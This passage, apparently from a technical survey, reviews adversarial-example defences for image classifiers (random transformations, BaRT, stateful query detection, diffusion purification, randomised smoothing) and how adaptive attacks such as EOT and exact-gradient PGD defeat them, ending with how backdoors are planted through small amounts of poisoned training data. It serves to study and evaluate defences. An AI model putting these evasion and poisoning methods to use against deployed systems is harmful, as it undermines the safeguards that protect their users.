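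The CIFAR-10 combination was easier to beat than colour reduction alone, which seems odd because nearly any image that beats the combination should also fool the model after colour reduction. The attack on colour reduction probably missed the smallest changes that would have worked. The rise from 3.86 to 4.76 on MNIST may be unreliable for the same reason. Still, the attacks give an upper limit on how much change an attacker needs, and He and colleagues describe the changes to CIFAR-10 images as imperceptible.

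One reason that combining the detectors helped so little is that they miss many of the same images. He and colleagues made adversarial examples for each detector separately and tried them on the other two:

| Detector attacked | Also fooled the pixel detector | Also fooled the middle-layer detector | Also fooled the final-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network that examines pixels | 100% | 43% | 96% |
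| Network attached to a middle layer | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| How typical the final-layer signals are | 21% | 18% | 100% |

If the detectors' mistakes were unrelated, a second detector would catch most of the images that the first one missed. Anyone who plans to use a set of filters can make a table of how often images that get past one filter also get past another. High figures for pairs of different filters mean that the extra filters add little.

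*ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three transformations can't handle every type of attack, but that many weak defences can complement one another. It therefore uses a much larger and more varied set, training a separate classifier on each transformed version of the data and combining their predictions, for example by majority vote. This may help against attacks that ignore the defence. An adaptive attacker can include every classifier in the attack's objective, although each one makes the attack slower.

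Gupta and colleagues cite He and colleagues' result, but reply that such combinations are static, whereas theirs changes with each input.

### BaRT and its defeat

The best-known defence based on a wide variety of filters is Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues published in 2019. It draws a random selection from 25 image transformations, including JPEG compression, swirls, added noise, zooming and colour changes, and applies them in random order with random settings. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), its inventors tested it with FGSM, PGD and an attack that combined EOT with BPDA. They reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences.

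*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, says that picking transformations at random makes it very hard for an attacker to prepare, because there are so many possible sequences. The number of ways to choose k of n transformations in order is n!/(n − k)!, so choosing 5 of 25 gives 6,375,600 sequences, before counting their random settings.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that BaRT had withstood the original attack because the attack was weak. To get gradients, the attack used small networks trained to imitate each transformation. In these networks, each output pixel depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away. Cropping and enlarging a 224 × 224 picture moves many pixels much further, so such a network can't imitate that transformation.

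They rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and ran PGD with different gradients at a budget of 16/255. This was the model's accuracy:

| Gradient used in the attack | 26 transformations | Only the 21 that have a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Mostly imitation networks, as in the original test | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| "No change" | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| The real gradient wherever there is one | 25.2% | 26.1% |

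Pretending the transformations changed nothing worked better than using the imitation networks, which had taken far more effort. This weakens the claim by Qiu and colleagues that EOT needs a filter with a gradient and fails without one. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend using only transformations that have gradients, so that others can test the defence properly.

They then built the strongest version of the defence they could, using a pool of 33 transformations and an automated search for the best settings. Ordinary EOT reduced its accuracy on Imagenette from 89.0% to 70.8%, which would have made the defence look successful. Their own attack reduced it to 6.3%.

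The new attack differs from ordinary EOT in three ways. EOT computes a loss for each transformed copy and averages the losses, but the defence averages its predictions before it chooses a label. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore averaged the network's raw scores before increasing the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one, which made the gradients vary less between random samples. They also gave more weight to the parts of the gradient that tend to transfer between networks, and used momentum, which keeps some of the direction from earlier steps. Accuracy fell only to 51% without momentum, and to 23% with the new momentum method but not the new loss.

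The attack needed over a thousand steps to reach full strength, but at each step it only had to randomly sample ten of the millions of possible sequences. The randomness slowed the attack and made the defence look stronger in a careless test.

The defence did better on CIFAR-10, where it kept 29.9% accuracy at 8/255. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) reports 29% for the original BaRT under a customised attack, and describes it as one of the few defences that have kept some robustness. But in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests, adversarial training alone kept 45.3%, and adding the random transformations reduced this to 41.3%.

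### Too little randomness, or too little protection

Attacks can defeat many random filters without EOT. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) rotated ImageNet pictures by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction before classifying them. PGD succeeded on every image with ten steps of five EOT samples each, and also with 50 steps without EOT. Each step without EOT uses a different rotation, so a long attack averages over them anyway.

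They repeated the earlier attacks on five published defences, this time without EOT. The attack on random resizing and padding had used 30,000 gradient computations per image with EOT, but needed only 200 without it. The attack on the image transformations of Guo and colleagues succeeded in 99% of cases with 1,000 gradient computations instead of 30,000. EOT helped only when the randomness was much stronger, such as heavy noise on every pixel.

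More randomness makes clean images harder for the model to recognise, because they pass through the filter too. Defenders usually deal with this by training the model on filtered images. But if the model learns to give the same answer whatever the filter does, then f(g(x)) = f(x) and the filter has no effect on the output.

Gao and colleagues show this with a simple model. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier goes by the sign. The filter adds a random number from a bell curve centred on 1. The table gives the results if that curve also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move the input by 0.5:

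| | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random filter, same classifier | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random filter, classifier refitted | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Refitted, with a vote over many random draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as in the last column. By that measure, the filter seems to help until the defender restores the clean accuracy lost to filtering. The middle column shows that, in this example, the classifier gets more inputs wrong under attack with the filter than without it. The filter only looks robust because the classifier had fewer correct answers for the attack to change.

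The same trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness appeared on Imagenette with up to six of BaRT's transformations. Training the model on transformed images brought clean accuracy back above 90%, but the success rate of attacks rose to nearly 100%. Gupta and colleagues' filter sequences avoid this problem because the model receives the original image, but they produce false alarms.

### Randomised defences since then

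Random filters remain popular, and the attacks used to test them still vary widely in strength. *DRIFT* (2025) describes a defence with several filters and shows that its measured robustness depends on the number of EOT samples the attacker uses. When the attacker took 20 samples per step instead of 5, robust accuracy fell by 6 percentage points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 at 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 to 20 samples still reduced accuracy by 6 points, so more samples would probably reduce it further.

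*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a randomised network, over 5 points above the best earlier result it cites for randomised defences. The network was tested against the random mode of AutoAttack, with 20 EOT samples. Sitawarin and colleagues had already tried that mode on their Imagenette defence. It left accuracy at 88.6%, while their own attack reduced it to 6.3%, so a high score against AutoAttack's random mode is weak evidence of robustness.

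*MOAT* (2026) uses random resizing and rounding to protect image models from inputs designed to make them slow. It argues that an adaptive attacker would need EOT, which takes more time, and that rounding makes gradients unreliable. These are real obstacles, but they may be small, since 200 gradient computations were enough to defeat an earlier random-resizing filter. That attack had a different goal, so only an adaptive test on MOAT itself could show how large they are.

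*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes a better argument for randomness. EOT optimises an image against some random draws, but the defender uses a new one when the image arrives, so the attack is a kind of transfer attack. For the purifiers it studied, perturbations made under different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08, so success against one draw is little evidence of success against the next. EOT may therefore be far from the best possible attack. This makes the defence harder to break with EOT, but it also makes surviving EOT weaker evidence that the defence is robust.

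### Trying the same image again

Most tests of randomised defences measure how often an attack works on a single try. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues consider an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and needs only one success. They call the attacker's advantage from this the "Nag Factor".

Suppose a random defence has a 95% chance of labelling each of 100 attacked images correctly on each try, and a fixed defence labels the same 95 correctly every time. Their accuracy on the first try is the same. After 20 tries, the fixed defence has labelled 95 images correctly every time, but the random one has done so for only about 36, because 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36.

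Lucas and colleagues tested a defence that takes a vote over noisy copies of each image. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and compared using fresh noise for every prediction with using the same noise each time. Fresh noise did worse as the number of tries rose, even with a vote over 100 copies.

Lucas and colleagues also compared fixed and random versions under white-box attack. For the voting defence, the two were about equally robust once the vote used five copies. Fixing the noise in a diffusion-based purifier reduced its robust accuracy from 88% to 67%. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and three patterns did as well as fresh noise. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the purifier's denoising, not its randomness. The drop to 67% shows that some variation did matter against that attack, but an attacker could average exactly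 over three known patterns.

A defender could use a secret key and the image itself to choose the filters. The filters would then vary between images, but resubmitting an identical image would always give the same ones. An attacker could still get a different selection by changing one pixel slightly.

### What a random choice can gain

Game theory gives a reason to randomise that doesn't depend on guessing odds. Suppose a defender has two filters, one image gets past only the first, and another gets past only the second. If the defender always uses the same filter, an attacker who knows which one it is will always succeed. If the defender tosses a coin for each input, either image succeeds only half the time. The gain disappears if a third image gets past both filters, and it shrinks if the attacker can retry, since at least one of two tries succeeds 75% of the time.

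Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They prove that when neither side randomises, one side can always do better by changing its strategy. They also prove that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. On CIFAR-10, their mixture kept 55% accuracy under an adaptive version of PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

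The proof assumes that the attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each input they change or for the size of the change. Without this penalty, there can be a stable but useless outcome in which the attacker moves every input towards the boundary and the defender can do nothing about it. The theory also covers only the average result of one attempt, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who keeps trying. The mixture consists of whole classifiers that the defender has trained to be robust, not filters in front of a fixed model.

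In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both the attacker and the defender randomise. They prove that approximately stable strategies then always exist, and they give a method for training a mixture of classifiers as the defence.

The 55% figure may be too high. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) argues that adaptive PGD is the wrong test for a mixture and proposes an attack called ARC. ARC goes through the classifiers one at a time, adjusts the perturbation to fool each one, and keeps the adjustment only if the mixture's average accuracy doesn't rise. For a small set of filters, ARC is a useful alternative to following the gradient of the sum.

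### Secret filters

Defenders can also try to keep the filters secret. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defence should not rely on secrecy, but secrecy can still make an attack harder. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) measured how much harder, using a model built like Magika, a system that examines selected bytes of a file. The defender secretly changed the positions from which the model takes those bytes.

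Hiding the positions made attacks prepared on a single substitute model much less likely to transfer. The researchers then trained up to 4,096 substitutes with different positions and optimised each file against their combined loss, which is EOT applied to guesses about the secret. The attack worked. Narrowing down the likely positions reduced the resources it needed, although it still needed more than an attack on a defence without a secret. They conclude that an attacker with enough resources can defeat the defence. Hiding the positions hardly affects accuracy on clean files, so it may be worth doing as long as nobody counts it as robustness.

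### Limits on queries

Limiting the number of tries reduces k in the formula. To keep the attacker's overall chance of succeeding below 5%, an image's chance of passing must be below about 1% if the attacker gets five tries, and below about 0.05% if the attacker gets a hundred.

Randomness is also more useful when the attacker has few queries and can see only the model's outputs. In a blog post, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues write that randomness adds noise to such an attacker's search, but that they found no evidence that it helps against white-box attacks. An attacker who sees only the outputs may still be able to work out which filters the model uses and average over them on their own computer.

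Other defences try to detect the attacker's search for an adversarial example. Attacks such as HopSkipJump send many slightly different copies of an image, so a system can store past queries and look for near-duplicates. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed the first such defence in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, along with a way to attack it by transforming each query so that it looks less like the others. *Blacklight* (2020) criticised their detector for resetting after each detection, which helps an attacker with several accounts, and offered a faster method of comparison. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that Blacklight cut the success rate of some leading attacks to as little as 0%.

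*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) introduced adaptive attacks that avoid sending queries similar enough to trigger an alarm, and found four stateful defences, including Blacklight, highly vulnerable to them. As *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains, the attacker can adjust the size and direction of each change to the picture to stay just outside the similarity threshold. Loosening the threshold would catch more attacks but also flag more honest users who happen to send similar pictures.

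Keeping a record of past queries works well against an attacker who resubmits an identical image, so it is sensible to combine it with a random choice of filters. But it can't stop an attacker who has a copy of the model, optimises the image offline and submits only that one image.

Some recent defences alter the scores the model returns. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies them by a random factor. In its tests on CIFAR-10, attackers who averaged repeated queries succeeded almost 80% of the time against one older randomised defence and 70% against two others. The new method reduced the success rate by at least about 45%. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) instead distorts the scores in a consistent direction, because averaging removes random noise but not a fixed bias. Neither approach is meant for attackers who ignore the scores. For instance,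 multiplying all the scores by the same positive number never changes which label comes first.

### Filters that change over time

Replacing the filters regularly may leave an attacker with out-of-date knowledge. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) does this with a pool of several neural networks that detect false sensor readings.

Replacing the filters forces the attacker to repeat their work only if the new filters miss different images from the old ones. In He and colleagues' comparison, 96% of the images that fooled one detector also fooled another, so replacing the first with the second would have stopped few of the old attacks. Replacing the final-layer detector with the middle-layer one would have stopped 82% of them. A builder can check this before each update by saving the adversarial examples that beat the old filters and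 running them through the new ones. An attacker who knows how the defender generates filters can also generate some and design the attack to beat those too.

Dual filtering combines most of these replies, because it picks both its filters and its outlier detectors at random and keeps updating them. Dasgupta and Gupta argue that an attacker would have to consider every outlier detector, which would take a lot of computation. That is true, but the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of detectors, and they compared only 19 methods.

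To stop attackers from corrupting these updates, Dasgupta and Gupta use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare recent inputs with the overall distribution. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the share of values below each point. For n recent inputs, a gap above about 1.22/√n would occur by chance 10% of the time.

Dasgupta and Gupta print the rule with the inequality reversed. They describe the test result, ρ, as a probability and discard recent inputs if ρ is less than 1.22/√n. But 1.22/√n is a limit for the gap, and large gaps are suspicious, so someone who implemented the rule with ρ as the gap would discard the normal batches.

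The corrected test can catch a flood of unusual inputs, but not an attacker who sends them a few at a time. With 1,000 recent inputs, the limit on the gap is 0.039. An attacker who sends 20 of them (2%) can widen the gap by at most 0.02, which will usually go unnoticed. One harmless batch in ten also fails the test. Dasgupta and Gupta vary the number of inputs at random to make the check harder to plan around, but this makes little difference. The test also protects only the retraining. An attacker who has already found an image that passes most of the filters can send it without disturbing the distribution.

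## Filters that need only clean data: generative purifiers and certified smoothing

A defender who picks filters at random or replaces them regularly still needs attack samples to find the filters. A generative model can avoid this need because it learns what clean images look like and pulls any input back towards them, whatever attack produced it. MagNet's autoencoder was an early attempt, but it missed half the attacks on CIFAR-10. Newer purifiers use diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, which model photographs far better than MagNet's autoencoder does.

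Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to clean images and teaching a network to predict the noise. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new picture by removing a little of the noise at a time.

### Adding noise and taking it away

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into an input filter called DiffPure. It works like this:

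1. Choose a time t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing but noise).
2. Add noise to the input x: x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε. Here ε is random noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises.
3. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0. Each step removes some of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise.
4. Give the result to the classifier.

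The diffusion model trains only on clean images, and the classifier stays as it was.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used a t* of 0.1, which makes α about 0.9. The filter multiplies each pixel by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models scale pixels from −1 to 1, so this standard deviation is about five times the largest change a budget of 8/255 allows.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise always brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones, but the two can still be far apart. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, an attack that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. The noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.17 in the direction of the attack. It therefore hides the change to each pixel but not the pattern across the whole image, which the denoising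 has to remove.

### How much noise to add

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much erases the object in the picture. *ADBM* (2024) measured the trade-off for a diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10, with the noise level given in steps out of 1,000:

| Steps of noise | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack (8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.4% | 42.2% |
| 120 | 91.0% | 44.5% |
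| 150 | 87.9% | 49.0% |

Adding more noise eventually stops helping. Lee and Kim (2023) found in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that accuracy under attack also fell after 200 steps.

Choosing this setting again requires attack samples, because tuning on clean images alone would lead to adding no noise, just as it led to the weaker colour reduction in feature squeezing. The best t* also depends on the attack. In Nie and colleagues' tests, it was 0.075 for attacks that limit L∞ distance, 0.1 for those that limit L2 distance, and 0.15 for one that warps the image. Estimating the right noise level from each input would avoid this problem, but *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found that it added no robustness on web-shop pages read by AI agents.

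### What better gradients found

In its original evaluation, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained model of the same size without extra data. On ImageNet, it kept 41% to 44% at 4/255, depending on the classifier.

It also seemed to work against different kinds of attack. With the same settings, it kept 70% accuracy against an L∞ attack, 71% against an L2 attack and 55% against the warping attack. A model adversarially trained on L∞ attacks kept 49%, 19% and 5% respectively.

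These figures depend on how well the attacker can compute the gradient. DiffPure runs a large network many times for each image, and the usual method for this stores the internal signals from every run, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. This method is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate in practice.

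Lee and Kim computed gradients using a few large denoising steps instead of many small ones, so that the calculation fitted in memory. Their attack, PGD with EOT, reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.8%, compared with 74.4% when the same type of attack used the adjoint method.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed exact gradients through every step. Their program saves only the image between steps and recalculates everything else as needed, which takes longer but uses far less memory.

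Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in earlier programs for calculating gradients through a purifier. One was a rounding difference that made the gradient calculation use slightly different time steps from the purifier. Kassis et al. also averaged over more random draws, up to 128 for CIFAR-10.

The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as the tests improved. The classifiers and test images vary somewhat between papers.

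| Source | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA with EOT | 81.4% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack with the adjoint method | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, fewer denoising steps | 46.8% |
| *ADBM* | Full gradients | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact gradients, one purification | 45.7% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact gradients, average of 50 purifications | 42.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact gradients, majority vote of 10 purifications | 39.5% |
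| Kassis and colleagues | Exact gradients, attacker needs one success in 10 | 17.2% |

BPDA did badly against diffusion purifiers because they alter even clean images substantially, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows, whereas blurring and JPEG compression change them little. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* reports that BPDA cut accuracy with JPEG compression from 40% to 8% on the web-shop pages. Against DiffPure, an attacker with enough computing power can use the real gradient instead.

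In the last row of the table, the attacker can resubmit an image, as in the earlier tests in *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024). A majority vote reduces the risk from resubmission, but each answer then requires ten purifications, and Nie and colleagues considered even one too slow for real-time use.

On ImageNet, Lee and Kim's attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 38.7%, only slightly below the accuracy under attack originally reported for the same type of classifier. Kassis and colleagues then reduced it to between 30% and 33% when the label was decided by a vote over eight purified copies of the image, and to between 12% and 21% when misclassifying any one of the eight counted as a successful attack.

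### Attacks that look like part of the picture

Ordinary attacks change each pixel separately, and the result looks like the noise that a diffusion model removes. Kassis and colleagues also tried changing neighbouring pixels together, which produces smooth alterations that the purifier tends to keep. They replaced the usual limit on the size of pixel changes with a limit on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to a person.

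DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with a vote over 128 purifications, and to 0% on ImageNet. With an adversarially trained classifier, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.8%. These results aren't comparable with those at the usual limit of 8/255, because the attack may change some pixels by much more. But they show that a filter can do fairly well within that limit and still fail on changes that people would hardly notice.

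Newer purifiers need the same checks. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. Its inventors reported 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues argue that the original test missed the gradient, because the input affects the result only through the guidance, which the test ignored. With the correct gradient, accuracy was 25.8% by majority vote, and 2.7% if the attacker needed only one success in 128.

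*TARO* (2026) confirms that the smooth attack reduces a version of DiffPure to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and reports that its own purifier is substantially more robust. That second result won't be reliable until others have attacked the purifier. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, but still uses it, with full gradients, to compare its purifier with adversarial training. *NADD* (2026) uses PGD with 20 EOT samples, which is a better test, but 20 samples is a small number for a process this random.

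### Denoising or randomness

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* found that DiffPure moves attacked images further from the clean originals, although Nie and colleagues believed that it recovers them. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance from the originals was 1.08 before purification and 3.64 afterwards.

Most of this movement comes from the random noise. When the researchers used the same noise every time, the purifier pushed similar images closer together, shrinking a cluster of altered copies from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. The purifier therefore weakens a typical perturbation, but it also moves the image at random.

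To separate the two effects, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, tested an attacker who knows every random draw in advance. The purifiers lost most of their robustness, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it comes mainly from randomness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* reached a similar result:

| | Random draws unknown | Random draws known |
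|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255), PGD | 71.9% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet (4/255), BPDA | 63.7% | 29.5% |

EOT lowered both figures for unknown draws to about 59%, so it recovered only part of what the attacker lost by not knowing the draws.

Lucas and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from fixing the noise in their purifier. Their attack was probably too weak to decide the question, since it still left 67% accuracy, and later attacks push DiffPure well below that even when its noise is random. Kassis and colleagues give a third explanation, arguing that an attack with exact gradients steers the diffusion model itself into producing images that the classifier gets wrong. They attribute the high accuracy in earlier results to poor gradients and to testing each image only once.

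Part of the disagreement is about whether protection from randomness should count. A defender can keep the random draws secret, so an attacker who knows them is unrealistic in most settings. But that attacker helps set a lower limit on robustness, because an attacker who doesn't know the draws can't do better. For a single try on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's real robustness probably lies between the 24% found with known draws and the 43–46% left by the best attacks without them. Both figures come from particular attacks, so a stronger attack could lower even the 24%.

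### A filter with a proof

Randomised smoothing avoids this uncertainty, because its guarantee covers every possible attack up to a certain size. Combined with a denoiser, it works as an input filter:

1. Add random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel.
2. Remove the noise with a denoiser.
3. Classify the result.
4. Repeat many times with fresh noise, and output the most common label.

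Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing the winner of the vote. If the top label wins with probability p, and p is more than one half, no change with an L2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it is 1.28, so the certified radius R is 0.64.

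The proof is based on the worst case. Suppose 90% of the noisy copies get the label "cat". The other 10% lie in regions with other labels, in unknown places. The worst arrangement for the defender puts all those regions on one side of the image, behind a flat boundary 0.64 away. An attacker then has to move the image to the boundary before half the copies cross it and "cat" loses its majority. With any other arrangement, the attacker has to move the image at least as far.

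This argument holds for any classifier and denoiser, whatever the attacker knows. It doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking is irrelevant.

The defender can't calculate p exactly and has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. To be safe, they use a lower confidence bound, a value that p is very likely to exceed. If 90% of the copies say "cat" and σ is 0.5, the bounds at 95% confidence are:

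| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.836 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.895 | 0.63 |
| Exact probability | 0.900 | 0.64 |

Using the raw 90% from a small sample could give a radius that is too large, and then the guarantee would be false.

### Using a diffusion model as the denoiser

Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images, so that it could recognise them without a denoiser. On ImageNet, 49% of images got the correct label with a certified L2 radius of at least 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead put a ready-made diffusion model in front of a ready-made classifier and certified 71.1% without further training. An earlier filter with a specially trained denoiser had managed 33%.

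"(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!" denoises each image in a single step. DiffPure's repeated steps give sharper images, but the diffusion model tends to add details that weren't in the original, so the classifier recognises fewer of the images.

These are their results for ImageNet:

| Noise σ | No attack | L2 distance 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
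| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros come from the limited number of samples. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability, at 95% confidence, is only 0.9997. With σ at 0.25, this gives a certified radius of about 0.86, so no image can be certified at a radius of 1.0. Certifying larger changes requires more noise, which lowers accuracy on clean images.

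A builder can produce a table like this from clean, labelled images and use it to choose σ for the attack size that matters. They need no attack samples, even for testing.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) has since raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It found that the denoiser estimates the noise imperfectly and so gives the classifier images slightly unlike those it was trained on. The method trains the classifier to handle these images, so it is no longer only a filter.

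### What the proof leaves out

The proof guarantees nothing beyond the radius. Cohen and colleagues show that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about the classifier, because any larger change would fool some classifier with the same vote shares. The proof also guarantees only that the label won't change, and the label may already be wrong.

The certified radius is small in everyday terms. Cohen and colleagues calculate that an L2 distance of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by 255, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 each. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also notes that smoothing can still certify robustness only against small attacks.

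An L2 guarantee is also weak against attacks that change every pixel. If an attacker changes all 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture equally, an L2 distance of 0.5 allows each to change by only 0.0013, or a third of one brightness level out of 255. The customary ImageNet budget of 4/255 is 12 times as large. For CIFAR-10, a guarantee against every attack within 8/255 would need a radius of 1.74, and the best certified accuracy Carlini and colleagues report at a radius of 1.0 is 36.4%. Warped images and smooth changes can easily exceed the radius too.

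Certification is also slow. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each CIFAR-10 image, which takes about two minutes at their speed of 825 images a second. For ImageNet, they used 10,000 copies per image and report 1.5 seconds per copy, or about four hours per image on one processor. A defender who wants only a label can vote over far fewer copies, but won't learn the certified radius for that image, and the label may differ from the one a full vote would give.

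### Compared with adversarial training

Lee and Kim compared purifiers with adversarially trained models of the same size on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack was usually the stronger test for adversarial training, and PGD with EOT for purifiers. The table gives the lower score for each defence, along with the certified accuracy that Carlini and colleagues achieved without retraining their classifier:

| Defence | L∞ budget of 8/255 | L2 budget of 0.5 |
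|---|---|---|
| Best adversarial training in the comparison | 63.4% | 78.8% |
| DiffPure | 46.8% | 79.5% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 55.8% | 83.6% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model | Not certified | 63.0%, guaranteed |

Adversarial training was clearly better under the L∞ budget, but the purifiers did at least as well under the L2 budget. The adversarially trained models date from 2020 to 2022. Adversarial training also needed a separate model for each budget, whereas DiffPure needed only a slightly different noise level. Better attacks could still lower any score except the guaranteed one.

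RobustBench, the standard public ranking of robust models, can't settle the comparison. Its original 2020 rules exclude models that make random choices, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because its standard attacks are unreliable against them. This excludes diffusion purifiers and smoothing by random sampling.

Someone who can retrain the model could combine adversarial training with a diffusion purifier, but adding the purifier can reduce robustness. Nie and colleagues reported that the combination improved robustness, but their attack used weak gradients. When Lee and Kim repeated the test with a stronger attack, an adversarially trained model kept 69.0% accuracy on its own, 58.2% behind a purifier with 100 steps of noise, and 53.0% with 200 steps.

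## Why filters for adversarial examples miss backdoors

Purifiers and smoothing rely on the model giving the right label once the attacker's noise is removed. A backdoored model gives the wrong label to a clear picture of the trigger, so there may be no noise to remove.

### A weakness and a planted rule

An adversarial example exploits a weakness that ordinary training leaves in the model, and the attacker usually computes a new change for each input. A backdoor is a rule that the model learned during training, so the attacker can choose one trigger in advance and reuse it.

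Attackers usually plant the rule by tampering with the training data. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues) gives an example in which the attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, labelled "speed limit sign". Training reduces the model's error on these pictures as it does on all the others. The model still labels ordinary stop signs correctly, so testing it on clean images doesn't reveal the rule. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) mentions attacks that worked after altering as little as 0.005% of the training data, or 50 examples in a million.

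The trigger can be large as long as it looks harmless, like a sticker on a road sign, which people ignore. The trigger can also be a natural object. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker could train it to label anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian, and then nobody needs to alter a picture.

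The two kinds of attack can overlap. Reese and colleagues cite backdoors that use adversarial perturbations as triggers, and others whose trigger is a nearly invisible change to an image's low frequencies. A noise filter might stop some of these, but an attacker who expects one can choose a different trigger.

### How a noise filter handles a sticker

Suppose a detector applies a 3 × 3 median blur to each image and rejects the image if its pixels change by more than 2 brightness levels out of 255 on average. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example image is plain grey and measures 224 × 224 pixels.

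An FGSM-style attack raises or lowers each pixel by 8 levels, more or less at random. If most of the nine pixels in a pixel's window changed in the opposite direction to it, the blur moves that pixel by 16 levels. This happens to about 36% of pixels.

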